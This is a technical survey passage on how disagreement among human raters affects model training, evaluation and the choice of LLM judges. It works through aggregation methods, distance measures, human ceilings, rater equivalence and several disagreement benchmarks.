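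The recorded answers aren't enough to recover the original response sets. The site would record the same 32–68 split if 32 people thought only "offensive" was reasonable, 68 thought only "not offensive" was, and nobody made a mistake. Recruiting more raters would make the 32% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of these situations produced it.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong LLM judge. Suppose the site wants a moderator to check every comment that at least half of its subscribers could reasonably call offensive. Judge A labels the sarcastic comment "not offensive" and judge B labels it "offensive". Standard validation compares these labels with the majority of the recorded answers, so it scores A as correct and B as wrong. But 60% of subscribers find "offensive" reasonable, so the moderator should check the comment, and only B would send it.

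A model may have the same response set as most people and still appear to disagree with them. If people who are torn usually choose "not offensive" and the model usually chooses "offensive", their different ways of breaking ties will look like a difference in judgement. Random mistakes by the human raters tend to distort the choice between LLM judges less, because they often lower every judge's agreement score by a similar amount.

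Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. LLM judges selected through forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though the difference would be smaller in a typical project.

They recommend letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Whether that is better depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the site only wants to predict which of two buttons subscribers will press on a complaint form, their forced choices are the right data. Response sets also leave out preferences, since someone who marks both answers may still think one is much better. Researchers who need both kinds of information could ask raters for all the reasonable answers and then for the best one.

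### How often people disagree with themselves

Some of the disagreement in a dataset would remain even if one person had supplied all the labels. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. That figure does not apply directly to moral judgements. People may be very consistent about whether theft is wrong but much less consistent about a lie that spares someone's feelings.

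The 25% is higher than the 11.4% of reasons that VariErr's raters did not approve, but the two figures measure different things. Recognising a sensible reason you wrote yourself is probably easier than reaching the same answer again from scratch.

People can change their answers without making a mistake. Suppose the 100 subscribers label the sarcastic comment again, with slips and tie-breaks independent of the first round. The 40 who would accept either answer will change theirs 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), and the other 60 will do so 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Overall, about 26% of the answers will change, and more than half of those changes will come from people who made no error in either round.

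When a rater's answer changes, researchers should ask whether the first answer was wrong or still seems reasonable. The time between rounds also matters, because raters may remember their first answers after a day and may have changed their minds after a year.

#### The limit on predicting individual labels

If people's answers vary from one occasion to the next for no reason that a model could know about, no model can predict all of them. The best it can do is give each rater's most frequent answer to each item. How often that would be right depends on how the inconsistency is distributed. Suppose there are two possible answers and raters contradict themselves 25% of the time.

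| How the inconsistency is distributed | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raters are equally unsteady on every item | 85% |
| Raters never waver on half of the items and answer the other half at random | 75% |

In the first case, raters give their usual answer 85% of the time, so about a quarter of pairs contain a contradiction (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). In the second, the model is always right on the steady items and right half of the time on the rest. Other patterns fall between these two. A model that matches 80% of individual labels may therefore have learned everything it can about these raters, or it may still have room to improve. Researchers need repeated labels for the same items to tell the difference.

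The limit is much looser for a model that predicts the share of people who give each answer, because switches in opposite directions partly cancel out. In the second round, the expected number of "offensive" answers to the sarcastic comment is again 32, even though about 26 people switch. A model could predict that share well without knowing who would switch.

Slips can still distort the share of raters who choose each label. If nobody found a comment offensive but 10% of raters slipped, its soft label would be 0.1 for "offensive". A model that predicted 0.1 would match the data perfectly, but it would have learned the raters' mistakes rather than their views.

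## Turning many labels into a target

After removing obvious slips, the news site still has several labels for each comment. It must choose a target, the answer or set of answers to compare a model with. Suppose five raters, A to E, say whether each of seven comments is offensive. D and E belong to a religion that comments 3 to 6 mock.

| Comment | A and B | C | D and E | Majority vote | Reliability-weighted vote | Soft label | Chosen panel |
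|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain insult) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 (thanks to the author) | No | No | No | No | No | 0.0 | No |
| 3, 4 and 5 (mild mockery) | No | No | Yes | No | No | 0.4 | Yes |
| 6 (harsher mockery) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 | Yes |
| 7 (joke about a referee) | No | Yes | No | No | No | 0.2 | No |

The panel has three seats, two for members of the religion and one for any other rater. The reliability-weighted vote gives less weight to raters who seem to make more errors. The site could also compare the model with each rater separately instead of combining the labels.

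A model that calls only comment 1 offensive scores 86% against the majority vote, 100% against the reliability-weighted vote and 43% against the panel. It agrees with A and B every time, with C on 71% of comments and with D and E on 43%, an average of 71%. (Comparing it with the soft labels requires a distance measure, which the next section covers.)

| Target | What it discards | When it is defensible |
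|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The size of the minority and who was in it | Most raters can find the right answer, or the site needs one decision and all raters have an equal claim |
| Reliability-weighted vote | Much of what unusual raters say | The question has a right answer, and raters differ mainly in skill or care |
| Soft label | Who gave which answer | The model has to predict how opinion divides |
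| Each rater separately | Nothing, so any remaining slips stay in | The model serves individuals, or researchers want to compare groups |
| Chosen panel | The views of people without a seat and of outvoted members | The site can justify who decides before it sees any scores |

A majority vote is riskiest when the rater pool contains few of the people who know most about an item. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger crowdworkers. A soft label would at least record that some raters dissented.

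### How Dawid and Skene weight raters

The standard way to weight raters by reliability comes from medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their method assumes that every item has one true answer and that, given this answer, raters make their errors independently. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, used it in four steps:

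1. Guess the right answer to each item from the raters' labels.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Guess the answers again, taking these error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

If the news site starts from the majority vote, comments 1 and 6 count as offensive and the other five as harmless. A and B missed one of the two offensive comments, so their error rate on offensive comments is 50%. C called one of the five harmless comments offensive (20%), while D and E each called three of them offensive (60%). The odds that comment 6 is offensive are the ratio of offensive to harmless comments, multiplied by how much likelier the five raters' answers are if it is offensive than if it is harmless:

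odds = (2/5) × (0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1) / (1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 1.4

This gives comment 6 a 58% probability of being offensive. Repeating the steps lowers the probability to 27%, then 7%, then less than 1%. The method finally labels the comment harmless, although three of the five raters found it offensive. D and E now appear to mislabel 67% of harmless comments, and A and B appear to make no errors.

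Seven comments are far too few to estimate error rates well, but extreme estimates also occur in practice. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for such models, notes that this fitting method often produces implausible error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper.

#### When a consistent minority looks unreliable

Giving D and E's "offensive" labels little weight would be sensible if they had clicked carelessly, but they may have understood the comments and objected to mockery of their religion. The method can't distinguish these cases, because it uses only the labels and assumes that one answer is correct. It can also disadvantage a minority more than a majority vote does. D and E's label for comment 6 won under majority vote but lost under this method, because their dissent on comments 3 to 5 reduced their weight.

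Before reducing any rater's weight, researchers can check whether raters' supposed errors fall on the same comments, as D and E's do. Careless raters should make different mistakes. If D and E had each picked four of the six supposedly harmless comments at random, they would have picked the same four only one time in 15. With 60 harmless comments and 40 errors each, a perfect match by chance would be practically impossible. Matching errors break the assumption that raters err independently, and suggest that the raters share a view or a misunderstanding. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping raters by how much they agree with one another, which would put D and E in their own group.

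The method's output is also easy to misread. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) lists the method among the techniques for turning labels into soft labels, but it estimates the chance that an answer is the one true answer, rather than the share of raters who chose it. For comment 6, it gives "offensive" a probability of under 1%, although 60% of raters chose that answer.

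Researchers now apply the method to AI raters too. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine labels from two language models and set the starting estimates from 400 human-labelled examples. The independence assumption needs the same scrutiny here, because language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

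### How far scores fall when every rater counts

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, compared models' labels with those of individual raters instead of the majority label, after trying to remove the raters' occasional mistakes. They aimed to recover each rater's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked the same question many times.

They estimated slips from people who had labelled the same item twice. If a rater departs from the primary label with probability *p*, two answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In Civil Comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, which gives a *p* of 17.6%. Correcting for this turns a 60–40 split into about 65–35:

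corrected share = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65

Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark.

| Task | Oracle's score against majority labels | Oracle's score against primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 100% | 62.6% |
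| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 100% | 79.5% |
| Objects in CIFAR-10H images (accuracy) | 100% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of ambiguous words (accuracy) | 100% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks toxic cases above non-toxic ones, and guessing is expected to score 0.5. A real toxicity model's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The oracle's recall on the "toxic" primary labels was only 49%, so about half of those labels were on comments that most raters had called non-toxic.

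If the correction for slips is right, the accuracy figures are upper limits for any model that gives one answer per item. The oracle's ROC AUC of 0.73 is not an upper limit, because the oracle answers only yes or no, and a model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher. The real model may therefore have had more room to improve than its near tie with the oracle suggests.

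The correction is also rough. When Gordon and colleagues estimated slips from patterns across raters instead of repeated labels, the oracle's ROC AUC on toxic comments was 0.81. They also tested the correction on people who had labelled the same comment at least three times, and it brought accuracy only 27% closer to the figure based on these people's most frequent answers. The correction also gives a model no credit for an answer that a rater would have accepted but seldom chose. Scores for toxicity still drop a lot under either estimate, while scores on the word-meaning task barely change.

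### Letting the user choose the panel

Counting every rater shows how many people will disagree with a decision, but the site still has to keep or delete each comment. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the person deploying a model specify whose judgements should decide. That person might ask for a jury of six women and six men, or give four of the 12 seats to members of the group a comment discusses.

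The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. It then draws 100 juries that fit the user's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. It also reports how often the other juries would reach a different verdict and can find the smallest change in jury membership that would reverse the verdict.

The dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. A version that used raters' social groups but not their individual habits was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individuals. The standard classifier's average error was much higher for Black raters (1.12)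 than for Asian raters (0.83), and jury learning nearly closed this gap (0.65 and 0.62).

The researchers recruited 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and analysed the juries from 16 of them. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's own raters. On average, using these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that raters disagreed on more than usual. Some of these changes may come from the system's more accurate predictions rather than the different jury, because the comparison changed both.

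Jury learning shows which people were chosen, but the choice can still be unfair. A user can leave out the people whom a comment insults, and how the user allocates jury seats can reverse a majority, just as weighting whole populations can. The jurors' votes are also predicted, so the people they represent never saw the comment or discussed it with one another. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their jury's make-up, and warn that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

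#### Predicting the views of the people a comment targets

Someone who picks a jury may not recognise whom a comment insults. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated this judgement with a model that predicts which groups a text may harm. A second model predicts how individual members of those groups would rate the text, using their demographic traits and their answers to a survey about their experiences online.

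They used the same ratings as the jury learning study. Their system's error in predicting the target group's average rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. It also predicted more accurately how much members of the group would disagree, which a single "group view" would hide.

Naming the right group was harder. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the system's answer was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. When it picks the wrong group, the predicted ratings come from people with no special connection to the comment.

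The improvement in predicting ratings may also depend partly on recognising individuals. More than 90% of the combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to only one rater, and most raters probably had other labels in the training data. The model could therefore have used a detailed profile to identify the rater, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments. A shorter profile, with only race, social media use and whether the person considered toxic posts a problem, predicted individual ratings as well as the full set of demographic traits and would be less intrusive to collect.

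Fleisig and colleagues say that such predictions should not replace members of the group. They suggest using them to flag comments on which the majority may be wrong, so that a moderator can look again or researchers can collect more labels from the people concerned. This is a sensible use, because an error then creates some extra work instead of attributing to a group views it does not hold.

### Dropping the contested items

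Some benchmark makers avoid choosing between raters by removing the items on which the raters disagree. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such benchmark, ETHICS, which tests moral judgement with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. One example asks whether it is clearly wrong to break into a building.

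The team collected its examples from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. For everyday morality, it avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. It then removed examples without enough agreement:

| Part of ETHICS | Agreement needed to keep an example |
|---|---|
| Justice, duties and short everyday scenarios | At least 4 of 5 raters |
| Virtues | All 3 raters |
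| Well-being | A majority of 7 raters on every comparison in a set |
| Long everyday scenarios from Reddit | At least 95% of 100 or more votes |

Removing these items is defensible because the team's stated purpose was to test whether models can predict widely shared moral judgements. A model that fails on such cases lacks something basic, and when nearly everyone agrees, a majority label does not override a reasonable minority view. But agreement among five raters is weak evidence of consensus. If the population is split 60–40 on an example, at least four of five raters will still agree 42% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases they will agree on the minority's answer.

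A high score on the remaining examples cannot show how a model handles contested questions. Suppose a model agrees with 95% of people's judgements on clear cases and 55% on contested ones. If 30% of its users' questions are contested, its overall agreement is 83%, but it would score 95% on a benchmark without those questions. Gordon and colleagues criticise this kind of filtering because users still hold the views it removes, and the model will still encounter the difficult cases in use.

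Hendrycks and colleagues partly addressed this with a separate set of about 1,000 Reddit scenarios on which votes had split roughly evenly. They tested whether models' uncertainty could distinguish these scenarios from the clear ones. Three models scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is chance. Those models date from 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The test is still useful because a model can predict the common answer to every clear case and still fail to identify the cases on which people disagree.

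Filtering also limits what the benchmark can show about culture. When raters in India relabelled the short everyday scenarios, their majority answer matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. The team suspected that many mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The scenarios had already passed a test of agreement among English speakers in other countries, so the figure doesn't measure how often people in India and the United States disagree about morality in general.

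LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue more broadly that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is, and that researchers should instead say which values they are measuring and whose they are. Putting the contested items back would not fully answer that objection, but it would make it much harder to ignore whose values are being measured.

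### One output, two answer keys

Even when raters mostly agree, a minor rule for settling their differences can affect scores. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) measured this effect on a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages.

The benchmark's makers kept two independent sets of human labels, A and B, for nearly every text. They also kept the gold labels they delivered with the benchmark and, for about a tenth of the texts, a new set of labels by expert reviewers. A user could reasonably have adopted either the gold labels or the experts' labels as the answer key.

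The researchers treated A and B as if they were the outputs of two systems. They scored each output against both keys on the same 2,628 texts, without changing anything in the outputs. The score, called F1, rewards finding the right passages and penalises marking extra ones:

F1 = 2 × passages that match / (passages in the output + passages in the key)

A passage matched only if its start, end and type were all the same. Most disagreements were about where a passage begins or ends. In one of the paper's invented examples, A marks "Dr. Anna Berg" as a name and B marks "Anna Berg", which counts as a complete mismatch.

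| Output | F1 against delivered key | F1 against experts' key | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 (3.23 to 6.27) |
| B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 (0.26 to 3.37) |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

A beats B by nearly three points under the delivered key, but the two are practically tied under the experts' key. In Hindi, A leads by 3.97 points under the delivered key and trails by 1.30 under the experts' key. B's 1.30-point lead could be due to chance, but the 5.27-point change between the two keys is statistically significant.

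#### A default that favoured one side

The cause was an undocumented default to A's labelling. When A and B disagreed, the makers were supposed to have someone label the text a third time, but they often didn't. In those cases, the delivered key kept A's labelling 98.7% of the time. This default decided the key for 10.6% of all the texts. When a disagreement did lead to a third labelling, the key matched B slightly more often than A.

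As a result, the delivered key was identical to A's labels on 83.4% of the texts the researchers examined and to B's on 76.1%. The experts' key matched A's and B's labels on about 70.5% each. Scoring A against the delivered key therefore partly meant comparing A's labels with themselves, and the same was true of B to a lesser extent.

This copying makes it hard to tell how much scores would change between two neutral keys. When the researchers left out every text on which the delivered key copied A or B, A's lead disappeared, but only 135 texts remained and the margin of error was about plus or minus 4.5 points. In Swedish, changing the key had no clear effect on either score, perhaps because the experts' labels also happened to resemble A's more than B's.

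The study scored sets of human labels rather than models, on a single benchmark. A and B followed the same guidelines, so models might differ from each other more than these outputs did. The 4.95 and 2.00 points therefore don't estimate how far a model's score would move. The same default could still affect models, since a model that includes titles in names would score higher if A also included them.

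Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep the individual labels, document how they settled disagreements and report how far scores move when the key changes. Makers can check for this bias without collecting new labels by counting how often the final key is identical to each rater's version.

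## Scoring the model and comparing it with a human ceiling

When the target is a soft label, evaluators have to measure how far the model's probabilities are from the shares of people who gave each answer. Suppose 60% of subscribers find a comment offensive. Model A gives "offensive" a probability of 70%, and Model B gives it 100%, as does any model that only states the majority's answer.

### Four measures of distance

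Cross-entropy depends on how much probability the model gave to the answers people chose:

cross-entropy = −sum over all answers of (share of people × ln(model's probability))

Model A's cross-entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3), or about 0.70. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues used to compare a model with different countries, measures how far the two sets of shares are from their average. The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the two shares for each answer, so model A's is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The Wasserstein distance is the earth mover's distance used in OpinionQA, and it also counts how many steps the probability has to move.

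| Measure | Exact prediction (60/40) | Model A (70/30) | Model B (100/0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 0.70 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Manhattan distance | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Model A is closer on every measure, but only cross-entropy gives B an infinite score, because B gave zero probability to an answer that 40% of people chose. Cross-entropy is also hard to compare between items. An exact prediction scores 0.67 on this comment, while a model that gives 80% to the right answer on a unanimous comment scores 0.22, which looks better. Subtracting each item's lowest possible cross-entropy solves this and gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nie and colleagues still preferred the Jensen–Shannon distance for ChaosNLI because it is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1.

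The Wasserstein distance suits ordered answers. Suppose every rater gives a comment 2 on a five-point offensiveness scale, while one model gives it 3 and another gives it 5. The Manhattan distance is 2 for both models, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. For unordered answers such as "cat", "ship" and "truck", the number of steps would depend on the order in which they were listed, so one of the other three measures is better. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting disagreement that used the Manhattan distance for unordered answers and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones.

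Cross-entropy has an advantage over Manhattan distance when panels are small. If 90% of subscribers find a comment harmless, five raters will all call it harmless 59% of the time. A model will then get the lowest average Manhattan distance by predicting 100% rather than the true 90%. With cross-entropy, predicting the true share gives the best average score however many raters there are.

All four measures can give too high a score to a model that hedges. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that a model can do well on contested items by predicting about 50% for everything, so it also checks whether the model is most uncertain about the items that divide raters most. A model can pass this check and still predict the wrong majority. In an example from *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human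 Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), 20% of people give an item a positive label and the model predicts 80%, which implies the same amount of disagreement.

### How a model can beat the human figure and miss the disagreement

Many evaluations instead count how often a model gives the same answer as a person, and compare the result with how often two people agree. On the comment that splits subscribers 60–40, model B always says "offensive" and agrees with a randomly chosen subscriber 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen subscribers agree less often:

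chance that two people agree = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Model B scores eight points above the human figure without representing the 40% at all. A model that imitated subscribers faithfully, by randomly answering "offensive" 60% of the time, would score only 52%.

| Split of opinion | Majority-answer model agrees with a person | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 52% |
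| 75/25 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 95/5 | 95% | 90.5% |

The model's advantage is largest at a 75–25 split and disappears when everyone agrees. A benchmark with many moderately contested items can therefore make a model look superhuman just because it gives the popular answer every time.

The human ceiling is the score people get when their answers are compared with other people's, using the same scoring method as for the model. When the score measures agreement on single answers, the name is misleading, because a model can score above the ceiling by giving more conventional answers than a typical person does. A model that gives one answer to this comment can score at most 60%.

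The human ceiling also depends on how much people disagree about the items. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when labels vary a lot, even an expert struggles to score well against the majority, so the benchmark can't distinguish the expert from someone labelling at random. If people are split 50–50 on a comment, both would agree with other people half the time.

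A human ceiling is more informative when the model has to predict the share of people who choose each answer. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) drew 20 of the 100 labels for each ChaosNLI item they used and measured how far the shares in this sample were from the shares in all 100. They also compared the probabilities of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with the shares in all 100. RoBERTa misplaced 26% of its probability on average, whereas 20 labels would typically misplace about 8% on an item with a 60–40 split. The samples had a slight advantage because their labels were among the 100, but this can't explain such a large gap.

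### HumanAgencyBench: a model against the average person

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 graded the assistants' responses, deducting points from a maximum of ten for faults listed in a rubric.

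To check o3's grades, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 ratings per response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the average human rating, compared with 0.320 between each crowdworker and the average of the others. The researchers conclude that this supports the quality of LLM judges relative to crowdworkers.

The result is good evidence that o3 predicts the average rating better than one crowdworker does. But a judge that avoids extremes can match an average more easily. Suppose five people give a response 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points and a model gives it 6. The model matches their average exactly, while a person's rating is, on average, 3 points away from the average of the other four. The model scores better than the people do, even though its rating doesn't show that theirs ranged from 2 to 10.

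The low figure for people may reflect careless ratings, real differences of view or both. When Sturgeon and colleagues inspected disagreements, they usually sided with the models, and they suggest that crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. But they had designed the rubrics, so their judgment is not an independent check. They also say that crowdworkers' ratings are not the truth about how an assistant behaved.

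### Scoring against one rater at a time

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, offer a procedure for deciding how to use people's labels in a score:

1. Ask whether each item has an objective answer. If not, score the model against one rater at a time and average the scores.
2. If there is an objective answer, ask whether all errors matter equally, however obvious the item. If they don't, again score against one rater at a time.
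3. If all errors matter equally, find out the true answers, at least for a sample of items, and score the model against those.

The second question can have different answers for different people. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see, but a hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than for one that 60% would have caught.

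Scoring against individuals gives more weight to clear items. Suppose a site has 50 clear comments, on which 95% of people agree, and 50 contested ones, on which 55% agree. Model C gives the majority's answer on all 50 clear comments but only 20 of the contested ones. Model D gives it on all 50 contested comments but only 25 of the clear ones.

| | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with a random person |
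|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70% | 72% |
| Model D | 75% | 52.5% |

D scores better than C against the majority label but far worse against individual people's labels. When D contradicts the majority on a clear comment, 5% of people agree with it instead of 95%. When C does so on a contested comment, 45% agree instead of 55%. Scoring against the majority label counts these errors equally. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes a weighting similar to scoring against individuals, which penalizes an error more when people agree more.

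Scoring a model against each individual and averaging the scores gives a different result from scoring it against a combined label. As in the earlier comparison of one and five raters per comment, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores higher against the combined labels of larger panels, approaching 100% for very large ones. Although a larger panel better identifies what most people think, the score against its combined label is a worse guide to how many people the model will satisfy.

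#### Where no method is justified

Resnick and colleagues find no theoretically justified way to score a model against human labels when items have objective answers that nobody can obtain and all errors matter equally. The problem is that a model may make the same mistakes as people. If human labels are correct on 90% of items, a perfect model would agree with 90% of the labels. A model that is right on only 80% of items could also agree with 90% of the labels if it repeated all the human mistakes and made as many of its own. Adding raters does not necessarily help, because in some cases comparison with one rater's labels ranks two models correctly and comparison with a panel of three reverses the order.

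They consider this combination rare, since people usually discover objective answers eventually, through a biopsy or an investigation. Ethics may be an important exception, since no later test will reveal the right answers that moral realists believe in. A realist could still use individual raters by accepting that obvious moral errors are worse than subtle ones.

### Rater equivalence

A model's score means little until we know how well people would have done. Resnick and colleagues propose reporting rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined judgement scores as well as the model. They estimate it as follows:

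1. Set aside one rater's label on each item to score against.
2. Combine the labels of one, two, three or more other raters into a prediction of the label they set aside.
3. Repeat this with different random choices of raters, and plot the average score for each panel size. They call this plot the power curve.
4. Score the model against the same set-aside labels, and find the panel size at which the curve reaches its score.

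The equivalence need not be a whole number. A value of 1.96 means that the model does as well as a panel with two raters on 96% of the items and one rater on the rest.

A poor method of combining the labels weakens the human panel's predictions and makes the model look better by comparison. For example, copying the observed shares after one "offensive" label would predict a 100% chance that the next rater says "offensive". Resnick and colleagues instead base the prediction on other items with the same labels so far. If two "offensive" labels and one "not offensive" were followed by another "offensive" 90% of the time on those items, they predict 90%.

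They applied the method to three earlier studies, scoring with cross-entropy after adjusting the models' probabilities to match how often each label occurred.

| What the model predicts | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|
| Whether people see a personal attack in a Wikipedia comment | 7.63 |
| Which of two images people prefer, based on Reddit votes | 2.39 |
| Whether people find a news event "certainly accurate" | 0.48 |

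Most of the Reddit images had hundreds or thousands of votes, but the votes predicted a person's preference less well than a poll of three people would. With the cruder method of combining labels, the equivalence would have been 11.41. The model for news events was about as informative as asking one person about 48% of the events and predicting the overall average for the rest. The equivalence of 7.63 is much less certain than it looks, because the power curve is nearly flat beyond a few raters, so a small change in score means a large change in equivalence. Without the adjustment to its probabilities, that model's equivalence was 4.24.

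Rater equivalence does not solve the 60–52 problem by itself. If every comment splits subscribers 60–40 and the score is simple agreement, the majority vote of even a huge panel never quite reaches 60%, so model B's rater equivalence is infinite. With cross-entropy, model B's certainty gives it an infinitely bad score and a rater equivalence of zero. An evaluator who cares about disagreement therefore needs both a comparison with panels and a score that penalises false certainty.

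By a rough calculation for *HumanAgencyBench*, the average of four or five crowdworkers would match another such panel about as well as o3 did, assuming that raters' departures from the average are independent of one another. This estimate is more useful than the finding that o3 beat one person.

Resnick and colleagues also warn against scoring a model and a person against different references. On the 60–40 comment, model B agrees with the majority 100% of the time and two people agree with each other 52% of the time, but most of that 48-point gap arises because the model is compared with the majority and the person with another person. They also suggest calculating rater equivalence separately for each social group, since a model equivalent to five raters from one group may be equivalent to less than one rater from another.

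### Predicting distributions and individuals: LeWiDi 2025

The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organised, LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements), tested how well current methods predict disagreement. Teams could predict each item's soft label, each rater's own label, or both. Fifteen teams took part, using four datasets:

- 7,036 replies that raters scored for sarcasm from 1 to 6;
- 18,778 social media exchanges in nine languages, which raters marked as ironic or not;
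- 500 pairs of questions that four raters scored from −5 to 5 for having the same meaning;
- the 500 items of VariErr, whose four raters could choose several labels.

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the system that won both tasks overall. They built it on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and trained it on more than 40 other datasets with varied answers, then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's label, they gave the model the rater's demographic details and as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit, an average of 16 to 35 depending on the dataset. For soft labels, they combined the predictions for all of an item's raters.

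The table shows errors, so lower is better. The baseline gives every item the most common label, or the most common distribution, in the training data.

| Dataset | Soft labels: baseline | Soft labels: Sorensen and Choi | Individuals: baseline | Individuals: Sorensen and Choi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Same meaning | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.362 | 0.119 |
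| VariErr | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.345 | 0.270 |

On irony, the system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline. It was still the only system to beat the baseline significantly on that task. Its Manhattan distance of 0.422 means its predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Some of that error was unavoidable, because these items had only about five raters each. The organisers provided two simple baselines but no human one, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement remains.

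Another team, twinhter, did better on the two datasets with only four raters. It trained a smaller language model on pairs of texts and raters, and its error rate on VariErr's individual labels was 0.124. Those two datasets had 50 test items each, so their rankings are less certain than the rankings for sarcasm and irony.

Earlier labels were much more useful than demographic details. When Sorensen and Choi gave the model only one of a rater's earlier labels, its error on the same-meaning task rose from 0.119 to 0.216. Leaving out age, gender and similar details made a clear difference only on irony, where the error rose from 0.289 to 0.295. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that information about social groups adds little once a model has data on a person's habits.

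The second-placed team used GPT-4o without further training, giving it ten of each rater's earlier labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's models learned some raters' habits, such as one rater's tendency to give a score of 0. But the models often predicted that everyone would agree on items that looked simple. In one exchange, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and the reply is "How old are you?" Most raters found the reply ironic, although nothing in the text makes this obvious.

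Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore show how well systems can predict raters whose ratings they were trained on, and a company can't assume the same accuracy when predicting how new users will react.

### When predicting individuals fails

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) studies a task on which people disagree mainly because it is hard. Raters said how two passages relate when no word such as "because" connects them. In one example, a man lowers a window and heavy rain is falling. One rater read this as "although it was raining" and another as two things happening at the same time.

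The researchers trained one model to predict individual raters' labels and another to predict soft labels, with either five broad categories or 17 narrow ones. Since the soft-label model gets no information about who is answering, they used its top answer as the prediction for every rater.

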